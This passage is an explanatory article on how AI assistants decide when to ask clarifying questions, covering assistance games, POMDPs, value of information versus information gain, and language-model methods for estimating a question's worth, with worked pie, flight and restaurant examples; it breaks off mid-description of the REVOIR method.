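# Asking questions and planning around future answers in AI assistance

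## What it means to assist someone whose goal is partly unknown

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering questions, writing code, booking travel or, if it controls a robot, clearing the table. People describe these tasks briefly and leave a lot out. Researchers study how the assistant should handle the missing information, and in particular when asking the person a question is worth the interruption. They draw on decision theory (the mathematics of choosing without full knowledge), robotics and interface design. The problem is common in assistants built on large language models, because users give them instructions in ordinary, often ambiguous language.

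Suppose someone types "book a flight to London for Thursday". The request doesn't specify whether a low fare matters more than a short journey, whether the traveller must arrive by a certain time, or which London airports are acceptable. The assistant can guess and buy the ticket that fits the most likely reading. It can ask a clarifying question. It can act provisionally, for example by holding a seat, and rely on a correction, which is feedback the user volunteers after seeing what the assistant did. Or it can first do the work that every likely answer would require, such as collecting Thursday's departures and filling in the passenger's details, and ask later.

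Some assistants already help people whose goals they only partly know. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game of placing and breaking blocks. The assistant cannot see the plan of the house. While the player marks the outline of the foundation, the assistant digs it out, which takes very little knowledge of the plan. When it later builds the walls too tall and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other surplus blocks. The final decorations are harder to infer because they depend on details that only the player knows.

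The **goal**, usually written θ, is what the user wants from the task, treated as a hidden quantity that the assistant must infer. It can be as small as one number for how much a traveller cares about price, or as large as a complete plan of a house. Laidlaw and colleagues count more than 10^400 possible plans. **Utility** is a number for how well an outcome serves the goal, so a cheap afternoon flight might have a utility of 10 for a bargain hunter and 0 for someone with a lunch meeting. When utility arrives step by step, papers call it reward. **User cost** is the time, effort and interruption that a question imposes on the user, measured in the same units as utility so that one can be subtracted from the other. The assistant's **belief** is the probability it assigns to each possible goal. A **policy** is a rule for what the assistant does in every situation, given what it has observed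 so far.

### How a belief changes

Suppose the assistant thinks the user may have one of three goals for the London trip. Based on past bookings, it gives a 50% probability to the cheapest fare, 30% to the shortest journey and 20% to arrival before noon. It shows a shortlist, and the user removes a cheap flight that lands at 3 p.m.

How far this should shift the belief depends on how probable the user's action would be under each goal. A bargain hunter would seldom strike out that flight, while someone with a noon deadline almost certainly would. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the chance of the observed action and then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

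| Goal | Belief before | Chance of striking out the flight | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fare | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.143 |
| Shortest journey | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.343 |
| Arrival before noon | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.514 |

One click has made the least likely goal the most likely. An answer to a question updates the probabilities in the same way. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you need to be there by noon?", and the chances of a yes are 10%, 20% and 95% under the three goals. After a yes, the probabilities of the goals become 2.5%, 12% and 85.5%. Some doubt remains because people sometimes say yes when they would merely like to be there by noon.

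Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write the rule as

b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) · π^user(a_t | s_{t−1}, θ),

where b_t is the belief after the user's action a_t, and s_{t−1} is the situation in which the user acted. The last factor is the **user model**, the assistant's own prediction of how the user will answer, act or correct. The third column of the table is a user model in miniature.

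The result can be no better than the user model and the prior that go into it. If the user model gives an action the same probability under every goal, the assistant learns nothing about the goal from seeing that action. A goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the user does, because zero times anything is zero. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning what users want, notes that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early version of the model described below, replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. Instead of writing down what the user wants, a designer has to write down what users might want and how often they want it.

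### The assistance game

To work out what a system should do given its belief about a person's goal, researchers use a model called the **assistance game**. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell described it as a game between a human player and an AI player who share a goal, which the human knows and the AI has to learn about through their interactions.

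In the formal version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, chance first draws a goal θ and a starting state from a known distribution. Only the person sees θ. At each step the person and the assistant both choose an action, the world moves to a new state, and both receive the same reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where a^H is the person's action and a^R the assistant's. The aim is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total

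J = E[ Σ γ^{t−1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ].

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person's policy can depend on θ, while the assistant's can depend only on what it has seen.

In an assistance game, the robot's objective is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This objective never changes, and observing the person only improves the robot's estimate of the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses coffee to illustrate why the reward should be the person's. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it would not help them by wanting coffee for itself.

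For assistants that converse, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define the state as the outside world (fares, seats, files) and the conversation so far. An action is either something done in the world or a message, such as a request, question, answer, correction or sign-off. The reward is G − C, where G measures how well the final state serves the goal and C measures the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong help.

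A clarifying question is therefore an ordinary action, like holding a seat. It lengthens the conversation, takes some effort from the user and earns no reward by itself, so it can increase the reward only by leading to better actions later. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, though neither teaching nor learning is an explicit objective.

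Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching incentive with a small factory. A person can make two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes people act as if alone will conclude from two paperclips that θ is above one half. If it started out with every θ equally likely, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 now to steer the robot towards the mixed batch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as though no robot were there is, in general, not part of the best pair of policies for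 the person and the robot.

### Fixing the user model

The best pair of policies is an awkward target in practice because it assumes that the person and the assistant can agree on their strategies beforehand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* objects that a designer cannot prescribe exactly how the user should interact with the system. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the usual assumption of common knowledge, that both players know the prior over goals. In theory, the person can then work out the assistant's belief at every step, but few people booking a flight could do so.

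So most designers of actual assistants fix a user model first and look for the assistant's best policy against it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing what this does to the game: it becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or **POMDP**, the standard model of step-by-step decision making when part of the state is hidden. The conversion is short:

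1. Take as the state the pair (s, θ), the visible situation together with the goal.
2. Let chance draw θ at the start and hold it constant. The assistant sees s and never sees θ.
3. Treat the person as part of the environment. After each move by the assistant, the user model supplies the person's response with the probabilities that go with s and θ.
4. Treat that response as an observation, which updates the belief by Bayes' rule.
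5. Keep the shared reward, user cost included, as the reward of the POMDP.

The assistant is now the only player. In the London example, it can see the list of fares and the conversation, but not which of three goals the user has. It receives the user's yes or no about noon much as a robot receives a sensor reading.

If the assistant knew the goal, assistance would be a Markov decision process, the simpler model in which nothing is hidden. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe the unknown-goal case as a set of these processes, one for each possible goal. They all share the same visible states, and the assistant can't tell which process it is in. Fern and colleagues also stress that the assistant's policy has to depend on the whole history, since any earlier action may be evidence about the goal. The belief summarizes that history, so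 two conversations that lead to the same situation and the same belief call for the same next move.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a different reduction, easily confused with this one, that covers the choice of both policies at once. They imagine a coordinator who gives the person and the assistant their policies before the person learns θ, and they show that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state space has |S| · |Θ| elements, the number of world states times the number of goals. In that version, the person is still a player with reasons to teach the assistant. Fixing the user model removes that incentive, unless the designer builds teaching into the model by hand.

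When the user model is fixed, "optimal" means optimal for the user the model describes. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), studies a case where the person uses actions only to encode what they have learned. The pair can learn as well as any pair could if the assistant decodes those actions correctly, but they can perform arbitrarily badly if it uses a different scheme. Because of this risk, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately make their tests harder by giving the assistant a user model that differs from the simulated user it has to serve.

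### Reward learning, the other design

The main alternative to assistance is **reward learning**, and Shah described both designs in an interview with the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, one module interacts with the person and estimates the reward function, possibly as a probability distribution. A second module then uses the estimate to maximise expected reward and can no longer ask anything. In assistance, a single module does both jobs, and asking questions is one of its available actions. Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, one for communication and one for action. Shah also separates a system's design from the way developers train it. Developers can use human feedback, such as people's comparisons of two outputs, to train either kind of system.

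### Where the idea came from

The oldest idea involved is the **value of information**, which is the expected result of acting after an answer minus the expected result of acting now, without subtracting the burden of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, neither of which was about software assistants.

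Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this style of reasoning to desktop software in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper described LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on p and on how much each option would help or bother the user, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. To choose between acting and not acting, Horvitz compared their expected utilities. Acting has expected utility p·u(act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(act, unwanted), and not acting has the corresponding sum. The program should act when p is above the threshold p* at which the two are equal. If unwanted help has utility 0.2, failing to give wanted help has utility 0.4, and the two right outcomes have utility 1 each, p* is about 0.57. The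 threshold is higher when unwanted help is more annoying.

Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly under uncertainty. When LookOut could not determine a day and time from the message, it opened the calendar to the appropriate week and left the rest to the user. This is an early example of an assistant doing work that is useful for several possible answers.

LookOut weighed one decision at a time. Fern and colleagues modelled the whole interaction as a POMDP with the user's goal as the hidden state, first in a 2007 conference paper and then in a longer 2014 article. In the article, they tested the approach in two game-like environments and on a tool that predicts which folder a user is navigating to. They treat the user's policy as given and don't require it to be optimal. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a second player in a game they called cooperative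 inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

Shah says the 2020 paper adopted these models and tried to explain their appeal. Shah and colleagues named conditional plans as one benefit. In these plans, later steps depend on feedback that has not yet arrived, so a robot can make a pie crust before anyone knows the filling. Another benefit was relevance-aware questioning. A household robot built only to estimate the reward function might ask where its owner would like to hide if aliens landed, because the answer is part of what the owner wants. An assistant that also plans its own actions can leave that question until an alien landing seems likely. A further benefit was learning from people's everyday behavior. A robot that sees someone collecting ingredients can fetch the mixing bowl during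 the same session.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most earlier studies used simple grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their Minecraft assistant was the first to go far beyond that. Others have since relaxed the assumption that the goal stays the same. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study two players who repeat the game over many rounds, with a preference that may differ each time. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this repeated game, with guarantees that require the sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins. They also prove that if the preferences can respond to what happens during the game, there are fundamental limits on how well anyone can learn to assist.

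## How the worth of a question is calculated

An answer is valuable to an assistant when it leads to a better action. To put a number on this, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, start from what the assistant could achieve without asking. Under the belief b, its best action has expected utility

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a),

where U(θ, a) is the utility of action a when the user's goal is θ. Now suppose the assistant first asks a question q. Each possible answer y has probability p(y) and would change the belief to b_y. On average, acting after the answer yields

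V_after(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y).

The value of information for a question q is V_after(q) − V(b). The assistant calculates this value for each question it could ask and subtracts the user cost c. It asks the question with the largest remainder if that remainder is positive, and otherwise acts at once.

A robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the user wants. It gives apple a probability of 0.5, blueberry 0.3 and cherry 0.2. The right pie scores 10, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the burden on the user. If the robot guesses, it should bake apple, for an expected score of 5.

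If the robot asks "Which filling?", it can bake the right pie whatever the answer, for a result of 10. That is 5 more than it can expect without asking, so the question is worth 5, or 4 after subtracting the penalty of 1 for asking. "Is it apple?" is worth less. Half the time the user says yes, and the result is 10. After a no, the probabilities become 0.6 for blueberry and 0.4 for cherry, so the robot bakes blueberry, for an expected result of 6. The average of 10 and 6 is 8, which makes the question worth 3, or 2 after the penalty.

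The worth of a question depends as much on the value of the pie as on the doubt about the filling. If the right pie were worth only 1.50, asking "Which filling?" would be worth 0.75, which is less than the question costs, so the robot should guess.

No question can be worth more than the expected regret of the best action available without asking. *Expected regret* is the average amount by which an action falls short of the best action for the user's true goal. Baking apple has a regret of 0 half the time and 10 half the time, so its expected regret is 5, which is also the worth of "Which filling?". *Act or Clarify* (2026), a study of when speakers ask a question back instead of answering, uses this equivalence between expected regret and the value of perfect information. In its model, the probability of a clarifying question rises with the expected regret of the best available reply. An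 assistant can check expected regret first, and if it is less than the burden of asking, the assistant doesn't have to evaluate any questions.

### When an answer can help and when it can't

For an ideal reasoner, the value of information is never negative. The robot could ask "Is it apple?", ignore the reply and bake apple anyway. It would earn 10 half the time and 0 the other half, the same average of 5 as before. Since the robot can always ignore the answer, being able to act on it cannot lower the expected result.

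The general proof has the same two steps. The beliefs the assistant might hold after the answer, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its present belief, so any fixed action has the same expected utility before and after. But V is calculated using the best action for each answer, and an average of maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The expected utility of each action is a straight line over the possible beliefs, and V is the upper edge of these lines, so it is convex (it curves upward). *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives the result from this convexity.

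Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking a clarifying question cannot lower expected utility under certain assumptions. The question must change only what the assistant knows, leaving the same actions available with the same utilities. The assistant must also update by Bayes' rule and predict the answers with the right probabilities. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average, so an individual answer can still lead to a worse result, as when a user absent-mindedly says "apple" and gets the wrong pie.

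A question is worth nothing if the same action is best whatever the user replies. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013, first presented in 1991) works this out for a choice between acting and not acting. Horvitz's email program, LookOut, made this kind of choice with a threshold of about 0.57. Suppose the program estimates a 30% chance that the user wants an appointment, and a reply would change this to either 46% or 20%. Both are below the threshold, so the program would leave the calendar alone in either case and the question is worth nothing, even though either reply would give information about the user.

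Real assistants don't always make the best use of an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that an assistant whose actions don't depend on its updated belief gains nothing from asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CLEAT* that misusing an answer can make the result worse, even if asking carries no penalty. If the robot mixed up the replies to "Is it apple?", it would bake apple after a no and something else after a yes, and its expected result would fall from 5 to 0.

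Huang and colleagues define the worth of a question relative to the assistant that will receive the answer. Their *residual query value* is the expected result if this assistant asks now, minus the expected result if it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. If the assistant would have asked the same question two steps later anyway, the question gets credit only for the improvement from asking it now.

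Another kind of imperfect assistant thinks of only a few possible actions and takes the best of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound its expected shortfall from the best possible action. If D is the range of possible results and each of K candidate actions has at least a 1 − δ chance of being within ε of the best possible one, the expected shortfall is at most ε + (D − ε)δ^K. If D is 10, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the bound is 2.4 with one candidate and about 0.58 with three. An answer worth 2 to an ideal reasoner is therefore certain to help an assistant with three candidates but may not help an assistant with only one.

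The calculation also depends on the assistant's beliefs, so an overconfident assistant asks too little even if it applies the formula perfectly. Suppose the robot is wrongly 95% sure of apple. It calculates that asking "Which filling?" would raise the expected result from 9.5 to 10, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking. It bakes apple without asking and is wrong half the time.

### Information gain

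A common alternative is to choose the question with the largest **information gain**, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A question's information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

Suppose the user might also want their house painted some day, in any of eight equally likely colours that have nothing to do with their taste in pie. For the task of baking the pie, the two measures compare as follows:

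| Question | Information gain (bits) | Worth to the pie | Worth after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which filling? | 1.49 | 5 | 4 |
| Is it apple? | 1.00 | 3 | 2 |
| Is it blueberry? | 0.88 | 3 | 2 |
| Is it cherry? | 0.72 | 2 | 1 |
| Which colour for the house? | 3.00 | 0 | −1 |

The question about paint has twice the information gain of any other question, but it has no value for choosing the pie. Information gain and value also differ slightly among the pie questions. "Is it apple?" yields more information than "Is it blueberry?", but after either question the robot has an 80% chance of baking the right pie.

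Questions like the one about paint can also look sensible. Huang and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. If it asks which airline the user prefers, it learns something about the user but gets no closer to choosing a flight. Asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. If we replace the task reward with log b(θ), the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true goal, the value of a question that carries no penalty for asking equals its information gain. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore behaves as if the user wanted it to be certain of the goal, rather than to help achieve it.

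They also tested the difference on ambiguous factual questions, with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the assistant and another model as the user. One version of the assistant chose questions by their value and another by information gain, and both took message length into account. With the most generous length limits, the value version asked 5.6 questions on average and scored 0.553 out of 1 for the correctness of its final answers, while the information-gain version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The benefit of choosing by value was therefore mostly that it took fewer questions. When the simulated user could also correct a wrong answer, the information-gain version had a slightly higher best score, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for the value version.

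Information gain is practical because it requires a belief but no utilities, and designers often don't know how much each outcome is worth to the user. *CLAIM* (2026), a recent method for language models, uses it to pick the clarifying questions that go into its training data. Several models answer the user's request before and after a simulated reply, and the method groups their answers by meaning. It then selects the question that most reduces the entropy of the answers. Irrelevant questions are unlikely to be selected, because a reply about house paint wouldn't change the models' answers to a request for a pie recipe. But entropy treats all disagreements alike, whether the answers differ on a garnish or on an ingredient the user is allergic to.

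### Questions that bear on the plan

An assistant that tries to learn everything its owner wants can end up asking irrelevant questions, like the household robot in Rohin Shah's example, which asks about aliens. Shah told TalkRL that the robot might start with a sensible question about when the owner likes to have dinner, and later ask what colour they would paint the house. A person wouldn't ask about paint or aliens because those situations will probably never come up, and only the part of the system that plans actions can predict that.

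Shah and colleagues called the remedy relevance-aware *active learning*. In active learning, a system chooses which questions to ask instead of waiting for whatever information people provide. A relevance-aware system asks only about what matters to the plans it is likely to carry out. Calculating the value of information filters out irrelevant questions automatically. If there is a 1% chance that the robot will ever paint the house, and knowing the colour would then be worth 10, the answer is worth at most 0.1 today, well below a user cost of 1.

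Even 0.1 is too high if the robot can ask later, since it usually loses nothing by waiting. Asking now is better only if the user may be unreachable when the robot needs the answer, or if the robot could prepare something in the meantime. Shah also told TalkRL that the paper describes what optimal agents would do without addressing how to build them. A real robot would need to predict its future tasks fairly well to know which questions to skip.

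*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) brought part of this idea into reward learning. Its method chooses questions that help find a good policy, whereas most methods at the time tried to make the whole estimate of the reward function accurate. In the paper's example, a robot collecting food for a person has time for only four moves and can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Both of the routes that might be best pick up the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the robot has to ask only about the apple and the corn.

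Their method works out which questions matter in three steps:

1. It repeatedly samples a reward function from the current belief and finds a good policy for each one. These policies are the candidates.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question with the largest information gain about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly which policy is best, but rejected this because two policies may earn nearly the same reward, and then it hardly matters which is better. In simulated driving and robot-control tasks, their method did as well as or better than earlier ones with significantly fewer questions. But it stops after a fixed number of questions or when the estimates settle, without weighing the gain from another question against the burden on the person.

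More recent work directs questions to the parts of a task that people taught badly. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that people can attend to only so much at once when they teach a robot. Their robot uses the teaching data to identify which aspects were taught poorly, then asks the person for preferences related to them. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. A badly taught aspect is a promising target, but by the reasoning above, it is worth asking about only if it would affect what the robot does.

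### Confidence thresholds and worst cases

A simpler rule is to keep asking until the assistant's confidence in its best action reaches a fixed threshold, such as 90%. To see when this rule is right, suppose that one question would settle the goal completely, that the right result is worth R and that a wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant has confidence p in its best guess, asking raises the expected result by R(1 − p). It should therefore ask as long as

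p < 1 − c/R.

For the pie, with c = 1 and R = 10, the threshold is 90%. For a snack worth 2 it is 50%, and for a wedding cake worth 100 it is 99%. Using one threshold for everything fixes the ratio of the penalty for asking (c) to the stakes (R), so the assistant will ask too much about snacks and too little about wedding cakes. The threshold also doesn't depend on whether a question would help. If the user hasn't decided on a filling, the assistant's confidence may stay low however often it asks.

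Dong and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two guessing games in which each question costs 0.05. A correct guess of an animal earns 1, and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10. In the medical example, an assistant with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, although the estimated value of another question was 0.70, far above its cost. An assistant that used the value of information to decide when to stop went on to the thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, the assistant using the value of information stopped after eight questions, only 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The assistant with the threshold needed seventeen questions to reach that answer.

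Dong and colleagues chose these individual examples to illustrate the point, but their overall results agree with them. Across several tasks and penalties for asking, the value-based assistant matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did badly when the penalty was high. In one test with a penalty of 0.20 per question, it averaged −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. With exact probabilities and utilities, the value rule would on average do at least as well as acting immediately, so it probably overestimated the value of asking.

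Both the threshold and the value of information require probabilities. A designer who doesn't trust those probabilities can use **worst-case regret** instead, which is the largest amount by which an action could fall short of the best one under any possible goal. The assistant then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the robot can also make a custard tart, which the user would value at 4 whichever pie they had in mind. The tart's expected utility is 4, lower than the apple pie's 5. But the pie could fall short by 10 and the tart by only 6, so a robot that minimises worst-case regret makes the tart.

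Measured by worst-case regret, "Which filling?" is worth 6, because it cuts that regret from 6 to 0. "Is it apple?" is worth nothing, because after a no the robot still can't tell blueberry from cherry and would still make the tart. An assistant that reasons this way is protected against a bad prior, but it can annoy people with unnecessary questions. If apple had a probability of 98%, expected regret would be 0.2, and a robot using that measure would have no reason to ask. But worst-case regret would still be 6, so a robot using worst-case regret would ask every time.

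### Looking one question ahead

The formula for V_after assumes that the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer. But the assistants of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues repeat the calculation after each answer and may ask another question, which contradicts this assumption. Heckerman and colleagues noted the same contradiction in earlier diagnostic programs.

The contradiction often does little harm. In the pie example, "Is it apple?" has a net worth of 2 if the robot must act on the reply. If the robot can ask "Is it blueberry?" after a no, it always bakes the right pie and asks 1.5 questions on average, which raises the net worth to 3.5. A robot using the one-step calculation undervalues the question but still asks it instead of guessing.

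In other cases, an assistant that follows the calculation asks no questions when it should ask several. Suppose a user wants to spend Friday evening with two friends, Ana and Ben, who travel between Leeds and York. If both are in the same city, the assistant should book a restaurant there, and the user will join them. Otherwise it should set up a video call. Each friend is equally likely to be in either city. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and each question subtracts 1 from that value.

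Without asking, the assistant expects 5. If it learns that Ana is in Leeds, Ben is still equally likely to be in Leeds or York, so it still expects 5. The answer is therefore worth 0, as is an answer about Ben alone. An assistant that looks one question ahead concludes that neither question is worth asking, and it guesses. But if it asked both, it would get 10, minus 2 for asking, for a net of 8. An assistant that maximises information gain would do better here, because each answer yields one bit and it would ask about both friends, though it would have asked about the house paint first.

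*Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the value of a piece of information as the expected utility of someone who observes it and then acts optimally, and it studies when pieces of information are substitutes or complements. Complements are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The two friends' locations are an extreme case, since each is worth 0 alone and both together are worth 5.

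Complements also arise when each answer is too weak to change a decision by itself. The email program above had a 30% belief that the user wanted an appointment, and a favourable reply raised it to 46%, short of the 57% threshold. A second independent reply of the same strength would raise it to 63%, and the program would act. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) uses the same reasoning to explain why the value of information can violate diminishing returns, the property that each new observation helps less than the one before. Where diminishing returns hold, choosing the best single observation at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. The paper proves that the value of information lacks this property even in simple models, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

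The number of possible question sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions, so evaluating them all quickly becomes impractical. Heckerman and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation, for use when no single question seems worthwhile. The program ranks the questions by net value, then evaluates the first two together, the first three together, and so on. If any group has a positive net value, the program asks the first question and starts again. With n questions, it evaluates at most n groups.

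This procedure would find the pair of questions about Ana and Ben if they ranked at the top. But every useless question also has a net value of −1, so the useful pair may not rank there. If three useless questions ranked above either of the two, any group that contained both would have at least five questions and gain only 5. After subtracting 1 per question, its net value would be zero or less, and the program would reject it. Heckerman and colleagues also have a fast approximation for large groups, but it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth of the hypothesis. The two locations aren't independent, because if the friends are in the same city, Ana's location reveals Ben's.

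It's hard to say how often one-step calculations fail in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which looking only one test ahead didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. They also cite a 1990 proof by Kalagnanam and Henrion that the one-step policy is optimal under restrictive conditions, including a deterministic link between hypotheses and evidence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list the short-sightedness of their own estimate as a limitation. Sometimes a better question removes the difficulty. If the user knows where both friends are, the assistant could ask "Are Ana and Ben in the same city?" The video call is the best choice if they aren't, but if they are, the assistant still has to choose a city, so the question is worth 2.5 and asking it subtracts 1. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will ask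 it, if it has thought of it, and after a yes it will then ask which city.

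## How a language model estimates that worth

To calculate the value of a question, an assistant needs the probability of each goal, the utility of each action under each goal, and the probability of each reply. The pie example gave all these numbers. A real assistant starts with only a request like "book a flight to London" and has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this by prompting a language model for each estimate separately and combining the estimates with a fixed formula. Neither method requires training.

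### Prompting for probabilities

In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, the assistant sees which flight a user chose on five earlier occasions, from three options each time, and has to predict the next choice. The user's goal is a set of preferences over eight features, such as price and number of stops. The assistant works in rounds:

1. The model outputs its belief as numbers. For price, it might give a probability of 0.33 that the user prefers lower, 0.33 higher and 0.34 that the user doesn't care.
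2. The model proposes questions that have a fixed set of answers (yes/no or multiple choice), so that the program can consider every possible reply.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible goal would reply. The program weights these predictions by the belief to get the probability of each reply.
4. The program adds a question and a possible reply to the conversation, as if the exchange had happened, and prompts the model for its belief again. It then calculates the expected utility of the best action under the new belief.
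5. The program puts these numbers into the formula for the value of information. If the best question is worth more than it costs, the assistant asks it and starts a new round with the real answer. Otherwise, it commits to an action.

Step 4 departs from Bayes' rule because the model reads the longer conversation and estimates every probability again, instead of multiplying its old probabilities by the chance of the reply. The new probabilities may therefore be inconsistent with the old ones.

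Dong and colleagues tested the method with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, in four domains. Two were the guessing games with animals (100 candidates, worth 1 each) and medical diagnoses (15 candidates, worth 10 each). The third was the flight task. For the fourth, they removed details from requests from a simulated online shop, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

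They compared it with assistants that never ask, ask a fixed number of questions, decide for themselves when they have enough information, or ask until their stated confidence reaches a threshold. The table shows GPT-4.1's combined results for the two guessing games. The totals correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

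| Method | Animals correct | Diagnoses correct | Questions per animal | Total at cost 0.01 | Total at cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when to stop | 68% | 53% | 17.8 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| 90% confidence threshold | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Always 10 questions | 60% | 78% | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Always 20 (10 for diagnoses) | 87% | 78% | 20 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
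| Value of information | 74–76% | 78% | 11.5–11.8 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

At a cost of 0.01 per question, the value-based method beat the best confidence threshold, 14.14 to 11.49, but the cost was so low that asking all 20 questions scored slightly higher still. At 0.05, asking all 20 scored only 6.00, and the value-based method came first. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to find the right number of questions for each cost. When the cost rose fivefold, though, GPT-4.1's average number of questions per animal fell only from 11.8 to 11.5.

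On the flight task, the value-based method with GPT-4.1 earned the same average reward with 1.5 questions as a fixed strategy did with four. In the online shop, it only tied with the 90% threshold at the lower penalty for asking, and at the higher penalty it did slightly worse than never asking (0.52 to 0.54). Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They presumably counted such small shortfalls as matches, because two larger losses with Gemini already account for the two exceptions.

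The abstract also mentions gains of up to 1.36 points in "high-cost settings", and Dong and colleagues kept it unchanged when the paper appeared at a conference in July 2026. The 1.36 comes from Gemini's results on the combined guessing games at a cost of 0.05, where the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative, always asking five questions, scored 3.65. But 0.05 was the middle of the five costs tested. At 0.10, the method scored 1.38 and a 50% confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored below never asking. The paper's appendix also gives different Gemini scores for the same games at 0.05. There, the method scored 4.05 and the best alternative scored 3.79, which would reduce the gain to 0.26.

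### Writing the list of possible goals

Nobody has a list of everything a person might mean by a request, whereas a list of 100 animals or 15 diseases is easy to supply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore have the model write the list of possible meanings, in a method called REVOIR ("Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning").

One of their test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played the part in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake, and there are several television versions. REVOIR handles such a question as follows:

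1. The model writes five interpretations of the question, each in a sentence, and scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. The program rescales the scores to add up to one, and these weights are the belief. On later turns, the model can drop interpretations and add new ones.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve a user with each interpretation. The weighted average is the expected reward of answering now.
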